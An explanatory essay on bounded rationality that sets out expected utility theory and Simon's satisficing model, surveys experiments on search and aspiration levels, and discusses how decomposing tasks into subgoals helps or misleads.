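# Bounded Rationality and the Heuristics of Human Choice: Simon, Tversky and Kahneman

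## What would a perfectly rational chooser have to do, and how do people simplify the task?

Bounded rationality is the rational behaviour possible for an agent with limited information, time and computing capacity. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, introduced the term in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* opens with a passage from 1955 in which he proposed to "replace the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rationality that actual organisms, including people, can achieve. Economic man is the imaginary agent of economic theory, who knows every option, foresees what each will bring and can solve any optimisation problem that results.

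From about 1970, two Israeli psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, studied how people estimate chances and choose among gambles, and found that they make predictable errors. Their research and Simon's both deal with heuristics, which are procedures for reaching a judgement or choice with less information or computation than the full calculation needs. How much a heuristic saves therefore depends on what the full calculation involves.

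### The full calculation

An option is something one can choose, such as a job offer. An attribute is a way in which options differ, such as salary or the length of the commute. Since a chooser rarely knows exactly what an option will bring, decision theorists describe it as a prospect, or a gamble written as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The prospect (−€10, ½; €20, ½) is an even chance of losing ten euros or winning twenty. Anyone who simply wants more money will prefer it to (−€10, ⅔; €20, ⅓), which has the same outcomes but worse odds.

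Most comparisons are less obvious, and for these the theory supplies a formula. Let *P* be a prospect with outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ, and let *u*(*x*ᵢ) be its utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. The expected utility of the prospect is then

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

or, as Simon (1985), in *Human Nature in Politics*, put it in words, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The rational chooser takes the option for which this number is highest.

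Expected utility theory lets people value outcomes however they like, so the rational choice may not be the one that pays the most on average. Suppose a sales job pays £60,000 or £20,000 with equal chances, and an office job pays £38,000 for certain. The sales job pays more on average, but someone with rent to pay might assign a utility of 1 to £60,000, 0.6 to £38,000 and 0 to £20,000. The sales job then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the office job 0.6, so the cautious choice is the rational one.

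It does require them to be consistent. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, or axioms, ranks prospects exactly as the formula would for some assignment of utilities. One of these, the ordering axiom, has two parts. Preferences must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two prospects and either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that someone who likes the first job at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, likes the first at least as much as the third.

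The independence axiom concerns mixtures. Take a person who prefers a job in Leeds to a job in Bristol, and offer two lotteries. Each gives a 70 per cent chance of the same job in York; the other 30 per cent brings Leeds in one lottery and Bristol in the other. Under independence the person must like the Leeds lottery at least as much, because the lotteries differ nowhere else. (A third axiom, continuity, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them.)

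Each of these conditions has its critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and several theorists have built systems without it. Psychologists long considered violations of transitivity common and irrational. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues objected in 2011 that the experiments often combined preferences held at different times, and a person who changes their mind from one day to the next has not contradicted themselves. Independence has been the least accurate as a description of behaviour. Choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 led theorists to develop several alternatives without it, including prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk.

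None of this settles whether the axioms are a good standard, because a standard need not describe what people do. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people choose, while a normative theory sets the standard for evaluating their choices. A prescriptive theory recommends a way of choosing, given that standard and what the chooser is able to do. The encyclopedia gives the example of Peano's axioms, which set the normative standard for adding whole numbers but don't describe how children add, and nobody would teach a child to add by reading them out. Similarly, when a person breaks the independence axiom, that is evidence against expected utility as a description, but whether the person made a mistake is a separate question.

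### Ten jobs and eight attributes

Suppose a graduate has ten job offers and cares about eight attributes, such as pay, commute, hours and colleagues. Assume for now that the graduate knows exactly what each job is like. The textbook method is to score every job on every attribute, weight each attribute by importance, multiply each score by its weight, add up the results for each job, and pick the job with the highest total. This requires 80 scores and 8 weights. Each job takes 8 multiplications and 7 additions, so all ten take 80 multiplications and 70 additions. Finding the highest total takes another 9 comparisons, which makes 159 operations on 88 numbers.

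In practice, the graduate doesn't know how each job will turn out. If each of the eight attributes could turn out in three ways (the boss may be good, middling or bad, for example), each job has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible outcomes, and the ten jobs together have 65,610. To use the formula, the graduate needs a probability and a utility for every one of them.

The graduate can shorten the calculation if a job's utility is the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. The expected value of the sum then equals the sum of the expected values, so the graduate can take the attributes one at a time and consider 24 possible results per job instead of 6,561. But this method can give the wrong answer when attributes interact. For example, a long commute matters less in a job that allows work from home.

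Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, is tiny by comparison. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. A common estimate now, associated with Nelson Cowan's work, is three to five meaningful chunks in young adults. Hertwig and Todd (2003), in *The Benefits of Cognitive Limits*, warn against taking very narrow figures too literally, since practice can greatly increase the amount of information people hold and process.

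The comparison needs care because nobody has to hold 88 numbers in mind at once. A graduate who works through the jobs in order needs to remember only five things: the running total, the present score, its weight, the best total so far and the name of the job that earned it. Five is already at the edge of the estimate, but the graduate can write them down or have a spreadsheet do the arithmetic too.

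With either tool, somebody still has to find out what the colleagues are like in ten offices and decide how much salary a shorter commute is worth. Redlawsk and Lau (2005), in *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice*, point out that the method works only if the chooser can translate every attribute into a common currency of value, which they call a "big assumption". People may not already have such numbers in their heads. According to Simon, experimenters who tried to measure people's utilities and probabilities generally found that both were inconsistent.

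An economist may reply that the axioms require people only to have consistent preferences, not to calculate, and that the numbers are the theorist's way of representing those preferences. After Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s, many economists studied choices and left reasoning to others. Simon thought that leaving out reasoning was what was wrong with the theory, and the counting helps to show why. If people do choose consistently among ten jobs with thousands of possible outcomes, some process in them must produce that consistency, using only the mental capacities they have.

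In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped build the modern theory of rational choice, pointed out that a person obliged to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The obvious repair is to include the cost of thinking in the decision and stop when more thinking would not be worth it. Savage suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it. Redlawsk and Lau ask how a chooser can know that the next piece of information is not worth having without first looking at it.

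### How people make the task smaller

Psychologists who start from these limits describe a person as a limited information processor, able to attend to, hold and combine only a little information at once. In *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2001) credit the idea to Simon, among others. In *Understanding Individual Decision Making using Process Tracing*, Redlawsk and Lau (2009) write that most of the behavioural sciences had by then accepted it as a starting point, but that few researchers outside psychology had examined its assumptions critically.

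Simon observes that to deduce the objectively best choice, a researcher needs to know only the person's goals and the situation. To deduce what a boundedly rational person will choose, the researcher must also know how that person sees the situation and what inferences they can draw from what they know. The assumption that people are rational predicts little until somebody has gathered those facts. This is a drawback of Simon's approach, and the older theory is appealing partly because it seems not to need them. Newell and Bröder (2008), in *Cognitive processes, models and metaphors in decision research*, describe the two approaches as rival metaphors, with decision researchers traditionally measuring people against economic man and cognitive psychologists studying perception, memory and problem solving.

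People simplify choices in several ways. In decomposition, they split a choice into parts and handle each separately, as when a cook settles on the main course before thinking about the wine. In editing, or pruning, they recode or leave out some of the options, outcomes or attributes before evaluating anything, as when a shopper comparing two phones ignores every feature they share. People can also use a decision heuristic, a simple rule for selecting among options, such as buying the cheapest detergent on the shelf.

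The graduate with ten offers could use any of these. Suppose five of the jobs are in one city and five in another, and two of the eight attributes, rent and distance from family, depend only on the city. Choosing a city on those two attributes, and then a job there on the other six, takes 34 scores instead of 80. Comparing all ten offers but leaving out five attributes on which they barely differ takes 30. Choosing the best-paid job takes ten salaries, nine comparisons and no weights.

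This three-part division is a convenient way to arrange the research, not a theory of the mind, and the parts overlap. A graduate who strikes out every job more than an hour away has edited the list, and has also taken the first step of a rule that eliminates options one attribute at a time. Other arrangements are in use. Redlawsk and Lau, for example, sort strategies into four classes by how much information people look at and how evenly they spread their search across the options.

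Across all such schemes, rules can be compensatory or noncompensatory. Under a compensatory rule, a strength on one attribute can offset a weakness on another. The standard example is the weighted sum, where a high enough salary makes up for any commute. A noncompensatory rule doesn't allow this. *Lexicographic decision rule* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, describes one of the simplest. The chooser ranks the attributes by importance, and one option beats another if and only if it is better on the most important attribute on which they differ. If that attribute is pay, a job that pays £100 a year more wins, however bad its hours.

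This sounds foolish when the difference is £100, but the rule spares the chooser from making trade-offs, which people seem to dislike. Redlawsk and Lau read the research as showing that most people usually do all they can to avoid trading one value against another, because doing so is slow, difficult and sometimes painful. On their account, people want a decision to be both good and easy, and they usually put ease first when the stakes are low.

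### Judging, choosing, and whose words these are

The word "heuristic" covers two kinds of shortcut. A judgement heuristic is a shortcut for estimating a probability or quantity, such as rating a start-up's chance of failure by how readily failed start-ups come to mind. A decision heuristic is a shortcut for picking an option. In the formula, the first replaces working out the probabilities *p*ᵢ, and the second replaces adding up the products and comparing the totals. One person can use both, guessing the risk at each firm from memory and then accepting the offer that seems safest. But good judgement does not guarantee a good choice, and an experiment on one is not automatically evidence about the other. Redlawsk and Lau make a related criticism of their own field, where most models treat a vote as simply picking the candidate with the highest evaluation. They argue that a good decision requires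 comparing the options on the same criteria, and separate evaluations may rest on quite different ones.

Simon introduced the terms "bounded rationality" and "satisficing", which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. The level that counts as good enough is the chooser's aspiration level. Simon also distinguished substantive rationality, which means reaching the right choice, from procedural rationality, which means choosing in a reasonable way. Tversky and Kahneman named the best-known judgement heuristics and the research programme that infers such heuristics from people's systematic errors, or biases. They also introduced the term "editing" for the first stage of choice in prospect theory. Expected utility is older than any of these ideas and goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Decomposition and the distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory strategies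 come from decision research more broadly.

Kahneman saw his work with Tversky as a continuation of Simon's. *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making* quotes him as writing, after his own Nobel prize, that he and Tversky had "explored a territory Herbert Simon had defined and named". The same article reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten objected that Simon never meant irrationality by "bounded rationality", but that Tversky and Kahneman's programme did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* similarly lists Simon's satisficing among proposals to change the normative standard to suit limited agents, and the heuristics-and-biases programme under failures to meet the standard.

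## How does Simon's model of satisficing work?

### From playgrounds to bounded rationality

Simon traced his theory to a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and their managers kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and staff to supervise play. The method in economics textbooks was to compare what an extra dollar achieves in each use and move money until the results are equal. But as Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, the managers couldn't apply it. Nobody could measure what a dollar of supervision achieved, and the managers disagreed about what a playground was for. One wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the other a place where children could play with adults on hand to help.

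In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that people in this position judge their decisions against smaller goals that they can measure. He said less about how they then choose, and later admitted that the book treated bounded rationality largely as "a residual category", meaning whatever falls short of omniscience. He described how people choose in two later papers, one in 1955 about the chooser and one in 1956 about the chooser's surroundings. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, note that the phrase "bounded rationality" doesn't occur in the 1955 paper and first appears in 1957, the year Simon reprinted both papers in his book *Models of Man*.

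### The model of 1955

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* begins with the same parts as the older theories. *A* is the set of options open to a person, and Å is the subset the person considers. *S* is the set of possible outcomes, and *S*ₐ is the set of outcomes that option *a* could lead to. The pay-off *V*(*s*) is the value the person places on outcome *s*. For the graduate choosing a job, *A* contains every job they could get, Å the ten they have in mind, and *S*ₐ the ways job *a* could turn out.

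Classical rules differ in how they use these parts. A very cautious chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while an expected-utility maximiser weights every pay-off by its probability. If each option has one known outcome, the chooser takes the option with the highest pay-off. All these rules need a pay-off for every outcome, on a scale fine enough to rank them. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He acknowledged that he also had little evidence for his alternative, which he based on everyday observation, leaving the experiments for later.

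His main change was to *V*. Instead of a full range of values it takes only two, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, and the aspiration level is the boundary between them. The search then has two steps:

1. Find a set of outcomes, *S*′, that are all satisfactory.
2. Find an option whose possible outcomes all lie in *S*′, so that *S*ₐ ⊆ *S*′.

Suppose the graduate would be satisfied with any job that pays at least £35,000 and lasts at least two years. The graduate looks for an offer that would meet both conditions however things turned out, and takes it. The graduate doesn't need to decide whether £50,000 for three years is better than £45,000 for five, or to estimate any probabilities. The graduate also has less to research, because a job that pays too little can be rejected without finding out how secure it is.

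Taken literally, the second step rules out an option if any possible outcome is unsatisfactory, however unlikely. This would exclude almost every job, since almost any employer could go bankrupt within two years. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* includes two looser versions. In one, the person accepts an option if its expected pay-off is high enough, and in the other if the chance of a low pay-off is small enough. Both are more realistic, but they require the probabilities that the simple version avoids.

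### The house seller and the chess player

Simon's best-known example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If the first three are $13,500, $14,200 and $16,000, the seller refuses the first two and accepts the third.

But this scheme counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, and anyone would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that this seller never has both offers at once. He added that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a good enough approximation when extra money beyond some point does a person little good. The second reply is weak for a house, since the $9,000 difference is more than half the acceptance price. The point about separate offers is stronger, but it doesn't help a seller whose acceptance price is far too low for the market. How well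 satisficing works therefore depends heavily on where the aspiration level is set.

In chess, the options are moves and the satisfactory outcomes are positions the player can see are won. White picks a move that might lead to one, checks Black's possible replies, and drops the move if Black has a way out. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. He estimated that eight moves by each side allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

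He called the estimate rough, and the saving may not be typical. Simon's 1953 draft describes what seem to be the same two positions as combinations, which are sequences where threats leave the opponent few sensible replies. The search would probably shrink less in quieter positions. Still, the figure of 100 fits later research on strong players. Simon reports in *From substantive to procedural rationality* that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before making a move. He attributes this partly to memory, since experts know where to look because they have stored many common patterns of pieces and ways of exploiting them.

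### Several goals, and standards that move

Classical theory, as Simon put it, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". Everything a person values has to end up on a single scale. His alternative is to keep the pay-offs separate and set an aspiration level for each. If *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the pay-off on goal *i* and *k*ᵢ is the level required, an outcome is satisfactory when

$$V_i(s) \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

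A graduate might require £35,000, a commute of no more than 45 minutes and a reasonable boss. A job that pays £90,000 but takes 50 minutes to reach fails, because the rule is noncompensatory and higher pay can't make up for a longer commute. The graduate therefore never has to work out what five minutes on a train are worth in pounds. Simon applied the same condition to groups, with one pay-off for each member. A committee can then look for a plan that is acceptable to every member, without deciding how much one member's loss counts against another's gain. The German economist Reinhard Selten later built a similar theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. His decision-makers have several goals that they can't combine, and they raise or lower the aspiration level for each according to what is feasible.

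The model as described so far doesn't guarantee that exactly one option will be good enough. If several are, the satisficer takes the first one found, so the order of search determines the choice. A house seller doesn't control the order in which offers arrive. A chess player who could force checkmate in two ways will play whichever comes to mind first, and Simon conceded that he had no theory to predict which one that would be.

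If no option passes, people can lower their standards. Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that aspiration levels rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. He took the idea from psychological research on aspiration by Kurt Lewin and others. People can also keep their standards and look for more options, which enlarges Å. Simon had seen this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options.

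One of these adjustments has to happen, or the search may go on forever. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a mathematical rule for choosing repeatedly among actions. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by the amount it exceeds or falls short of the aspiration level. When every action falls short, the ones tried most often get the worst scores, so the chooser keeps switching to the others and never settles. The paper has no human subjects, but a person with impossible standards could get stuck in much the same way.

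### An organism looking for food

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon considered how little reasoning a creature could survive on. He imagined an organism that needs only to eat and lives on a plain with food at a few points. It wanders at random until it sees food, then heads straight for it.

Let *p* be the proportion of points with food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each point, and *v* the number of moves ahead that the organism can see. Each move brings about *d*ᵛ new points into view. If the organism can last *H* moves between meals, it must see food within *H* − *v* moves to have time to reach it. Its chance of starving before the next meal is then

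$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism can go 100 moves without eating. Its chance of starving is about 1 in 16,000 if it can see three moves ahead, but 38 per cent if it can see only two. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows how much vision and direct movement matter when food is rare.

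The organism never compares two heaps of food or calculates a probability. Simon argued that it could handle several needs in much the same way, without a utility function, by attending to each need before the stores for it run out. But its survival also depends on how much food its environment contains. If food becomes ten times rarer, an organism that can see three moves ahead and behaves exactly as before has a 38 per cent chance of starving, up from 1 in 16,000.

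Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Behaviour depends on both, so a psychologist who studies only the mind can't tell whether a simple rule is sensible. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, considers the environment's structure one of the most important factors in Simon's theory, and researchers on ecological rationality after Simon made it central to theirs.

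### Good answers and good methods

By the 1970s Simon was describing his disagreement with economists as one between substantive rationality, or reaching the right choice, and procedural rationality, or choosing in a reasonable way. One of his examples in *From substantive to procedural rationality* is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. An economist can work out the substantively rational answer from the prices and nutritional contents of the foods, without knowing anything about the people who will eat the diet. A psychologist is more interested in how a shopper with a limited budget looks for such a diet.

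A person can choose sensibly without finding the best answer when that answer is hard to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. Simon wrote that no present or prospective computer could find the best answer to large problems of this type. That was too pessimistic, because computers have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without listing them. But a salesman with a map and a pencil can't do that, and it would be odd to call him irrational for planning a sensible route that turns out to be 3 per cent longer than the shortest one.

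Simon had met the same problem as an adviser to businesses. In his Nobel lecture, he says that planners can make a problem manageable in two ways. They can simplify their picture of the world until they can calculate the best answer, or keep a more realistic picture and accept a satisfactory answer. He counted both as satisficing and thought neither was better in general. He and his colleagues used the first approach for a company deciding how much to produce when sales fluctuate. They assumed that every cost followed a quadratic curve, which made the best plan easy to compute, though it was best only if the assumption was true.

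### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

Many economists accept that searching is costly but see no need for a new theory. In 1961 George Stigler, using the example of shopping for a second-hand car, proposed that a rational buyer decides in advance how many sellers to try, choosing the number at which the cost of trying one more equals the expected gain. Later theorists, such as John McCall in 1970, used similar reasoning to show that people who receive offers one at a time should accept the first above a certain level. On this view, the aspiration level is just the level at which it is best to stop searching, and a satisficer is a maximiser who has counted all the costs. Once the utility function includes the cost of computing, the problem is again one of standard maximisation. Giarlotta and Petralia give this as one possible reason why Simon's ideas were slow to influence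 economics.

Simon worked out the best policy for the house seller in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Each day, the seller should accept an offer only if it is at least as much as they can expect to get by refusing it and following the best policy from then on. The seller finds the lowest acceptable price for each day by starting at the last day and working backwards.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third. On day three the seller has to take the offer, which is worth $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price on day two is $15,000. A seller who reaches day two will turn down $12,000 and wait for an expected $15,000, so the expected sale price is the average of $15,000, $15,000 and $18,000. That is $16,000, which becomes the acceptance price on day one. A seller who follows these acceptance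 prices can expect $16,667. A satisficer who accepts anything from $15,000 up on the first two days can expect $16,333, or 2 per cent less.

A satisficer needs much less information than an optimizer. Simon pointed out that to set the best acceptance price, a seller must know how likely every offer is on every later day. A seller who already has an acceptance price only needs to compare it with the latest offer. Real sellers, he suggested, start high and adjust as offers come in. More generally, he argued that people don't know what it will cost to find further options and have no fixed weights for comparing their goals. The effort of thinking, which had troubled Savage, is a further difficulty for optimizing. In *When and how to satisfice*, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) cite the economist John Conlisk's point that accounting for this effort leads to an infinite regress, since working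 out how much to calculate is itself a calculation.

How hard it is to find the best stopping point depends on what the searcher knows. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), a searcher who knows how the offers are distributed only has to look one step ahead and stop when one more search would cost more than its expected benefit. If the searcher has to learn the distribution from incomplete information, this rule can fail, and the problem in general has no simple formula as its solution. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) optimises the aspiration level itself. As the cost of searching rises, the best level falls, and aiming too high becomes a worse mistake than aiming too low. But calculating the best level requires knowing what rewards are available, which is usually what the searcher is trying to find out.

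Simon's reply is therefore convincing as an account of how people think, because outside simple cases they are unlikely to be calculating the best place to stop. His reply is less effective against Milton Friedman's position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "as if" method. Friedman didn't mind whether people made the calculations, as long as they behaved as if they had. Simon allowed that if aspiration levels adapt to experience, people might in the long run make the same choices as someone who optimises with search costs. Experiments can test whether they do.

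### Do people search this way?

Satisficing is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any choice. A shopper who picks the worst phone in the shop may have looked at it first and had low standards. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin dealt with this by recording what people would have chosen at each moment as they searched.

In the experiment, students at New York University chose among sums of money written out in words as additions and subtractions. A list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each took three or seven operations to work out. In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38 per cent of rounds and lost an average of $3.12 a round. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

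In the second version, 76 students faced 1,066 lists and could change their selection whenever they liked. Their payment depended on the option selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep their best find so far selected, and their clicks showed how each search progressed. For 68 of the 76, the selections moved from lower to higher values far more consistently than chance would produce, as they should if people check options one by one and keep the best.

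The researchers then estimated the aspiration level for each type of list. A rule that students stop once they find an option above that level, and otherwise continue, matched about 86 per cent of decisions on the simple lists and 78 per cent on the complicated ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule of stopping after a fixed time did badly, because students stopped quickly when the first options they saw were good. The researchers also considered whether students had checked every option but miscalculated. When they simulated this for the hardest lists in the second version, the simulated students missed the best option 44 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for real students.

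These results support Simon's description of the search, but McCall's rational searcher also stops at a fixed level. What separates the two theories is where the level is and how it changes. For a person who examines options one at a time, the best level *R* satisfies

$$\int_R^\infty (z-R)\,dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q}$$

Here *F* is the distribution of values, κ is the cost of examining an option for one period, and *q* is the chance that this will reveal its value. The left side is the expected gain from examining one more option and the right side is the expected cost. Harder sums should therefore lower the level. The number of options doesn't appear in the equation, so a longer list should make no difference. Caplin and colleagues estimated these levels, in dollars:

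| List | Ordinary version | Random-moment version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 options, three operations | 10.05 | 10.17 |
| 10 options, seven operations | 8.41 | 6.34 |
| 20 options, three operations | 11.73 | 11.22 |
| 20 options, seven operations | 8.39 | 8.92 |
| 40 options, three operations | 16.38 | 15.15 |
| 40 options, seven operations | 10.39 | 10.07 |

The students lowered their standards for harder sums, but they generally made the mistake of raising them for longer lists. If they cared only about their earnings, then in the ordinary version a level of $10.05 is right when examining one more option takes about 32 cents' worth of effort, and $16.38 is right when it takes about 6 cents' worth. But the simple sums were equally hard on the short and long lists.

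In the random-moment version, further effort is less and less likely to affect the payment as a round goes on, so an optimiser's aspiration level should be lower than in the ordinary version and should keep falling. Students' aspiration levels were lower for four of the six types of list, but the researchers found no good evidence that they fell during a round. They suggest that students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching a larger selection also teaches people what is available. That explanation is plausible but untested. The experiment is also limited because it could not record options that students examined and rejected without clicking, and because few choices outside a laboratory have a correct answer in dollars.

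Hey and colleagues studied how people set aspiration levels when they know almost nothing about the available pay-offs. They gave 48 people 100 problems each, with hidden pay-offs between 1 and 100 and no way to judge how likely each value was. Subjects could take the lowest pay-off for free, pay a fee to get the highest, or pay a smaller fee to ask whether any pay-off reached a level they chose. They could ask again with a new level for another fee.

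The experiment tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people try to minimise the most they could regret. Under this theory, they should set each aspiration level halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. The first level is about 50, and if the answer is yes, the next is about 75. Subjects came fairly close to this but tended to aim somewhat too high. They were much worse at deciding when to satisfice. Only 56 per cent of their decisions matched the theory, and they took the free option in half of the problems when they should have taken it in 17.5 per cent. They still earned more than they would have by following the theory, an average of 31.8 units per problem against 24.3. Some of them were probably pursuing a different aim, such as the highest average income, so departing from Manski's theory wasn't necessarily a mistake.

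Evidence from real shopping is less favourable. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, points out that a satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at all of them. Babur De los Santos, Ali Hortaçsu and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2012) examined browsing records from 2002 and 2004 and found that people buying books online often went back to a shop they had visited earlier. A shopper who takes the first acceptable price has no reason to do that. These buyers behaved more like people who decide to check a few shops and then pick the cheapest.

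In one experiment, *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (2026), participants opened up to ten boxes in order and could accept the sum of money in any of them. About 41 per cent stopped at one of the first three boxes, and 50 per cent at the sixth, ninth or tenth. In the classic version of this problem, where only finding the best box counts, the best policy is to pass over the first three and then take the first box that beats them all. By that standard, many people stopped too soon. Modest aspirations would explain this, but so would impatience. The experimenters were also mainly studying nudges, changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to influence it.

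## When does splitting a choice into parts help, and when does it mislead?

A satisficer saves work by stopping early, but people can also save work by dividing it. Psychologists have studied three ways of doing so. A cook can split making dinner into subgoals, such as choosing a recipe and buying the ingredients. An investor can make several decisions separately, without considering their combined effect. A mechanic estimating how likely a car is to break down can split that event into its possible causes, such as a flat battery or a blocked fuel line, and judge how likely each one is.

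Splitting a choice into parts can mislead if the parts depend on each other. The graduate who chose a city before choosing a job needed only 34 scores instead of 80. But suppose Leeds scores 10 for rent and distance from family and Bristol scores 8, while the best job in Leeds is worth 20 and the best in Bristol is worth 25. The graduate moves to Leeds for a total of 30, when Bristol would have given 33, because they chose the city without considering the jobs there.

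### The two watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, explained the advantage of building in parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a subassembly that holds on its own, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, only the group he is working on falls apart.

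Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and his chance of doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to add only ten in a row, which he manages about nine times out of ten.

To compare their speeds, let *p* be the chance of a call at each step and *E*ₖ the average number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, and before each attempt the watchmaker has to assemble the other *k* − 1 parts. So *E*ₖ = (1 + *E*ₖ₋₁)/(1 − *p*), which gives

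$$E_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}$$

With *k* = 1,000, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group of ten. His watch takes 111 groups (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the final assembly), or 1,174 steps, so Hora works about 1,970 times as fast.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT computing course, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing an error in the calculation. Simon had multiplied by the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly.

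Hora's method also adds work, because he has to join the groups. If nobody ever telephoned, Tempus would need 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a call at each step, Hora would be only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus. Nearly all of his advantage comes from the high chance that a long sequence will fail.

Simon applied the same idea to solving problems. In his example, a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set them one at a time in about 500 attempts. The separate dials help only because of the clicks, since without them the burglar can't tell whether one dial is right until all ten are.

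Few real systems separate as cleanly as the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to affect each other. An engineer can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a room's temperatures over an hour, and needs only the average temperature of each room to predict changes over a day. Simon expected most complex systems to be like this, because systems built from stable parts are more likely to survive.

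The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, called this "a little optimistic". He objected that the connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Saltzer raises a more practical difficulty. The right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and people who split up a task have the same problem.

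### Where people break up a task

A person planning a long series of moves is much like Tempus, because anyone who loses their place may have to start again. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) describes simulated planners with this weakness. Planning directly from one subgoal to the next, skipping the small steps between, could make the difference between reaching the goal and failing.

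Subgoals also reduce the number of options to search. If a traveller has three choices at every junction and the destination is ten junctions away, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of turns. A traveller who knows a good halfway point can plan two journeys of five junctions, each with 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which leaves 486 to consider. This helps only if the halfway point is close to a good route and the traveller knows about it in advance.

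In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Quentin Huys and colleagues studied whether people choose their subgoals well. Participants moved among six states, winning or losing points with each move, and had to plan several moves ahead. They split long sequences into shorter ones in a way that reduced calculation nearly as much as possible. They were less careful within each part, where they often took the move that looked best at the time and stopped considering sequences that began with a large loss. They also came to reuse favourite sequences of moves as if each were a single action.

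*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of which subgoals are worth having. In one example, a person is walking from work to a post office, a trip they rarely make, but they know the way to a café from which the post office is easy to reach. Going through the café may make the walk a little longer, but it makes the planning much easier. The theory is a form of resource-rational analysis, which judges a way of thinking by the value of its results minus the computation it requires.

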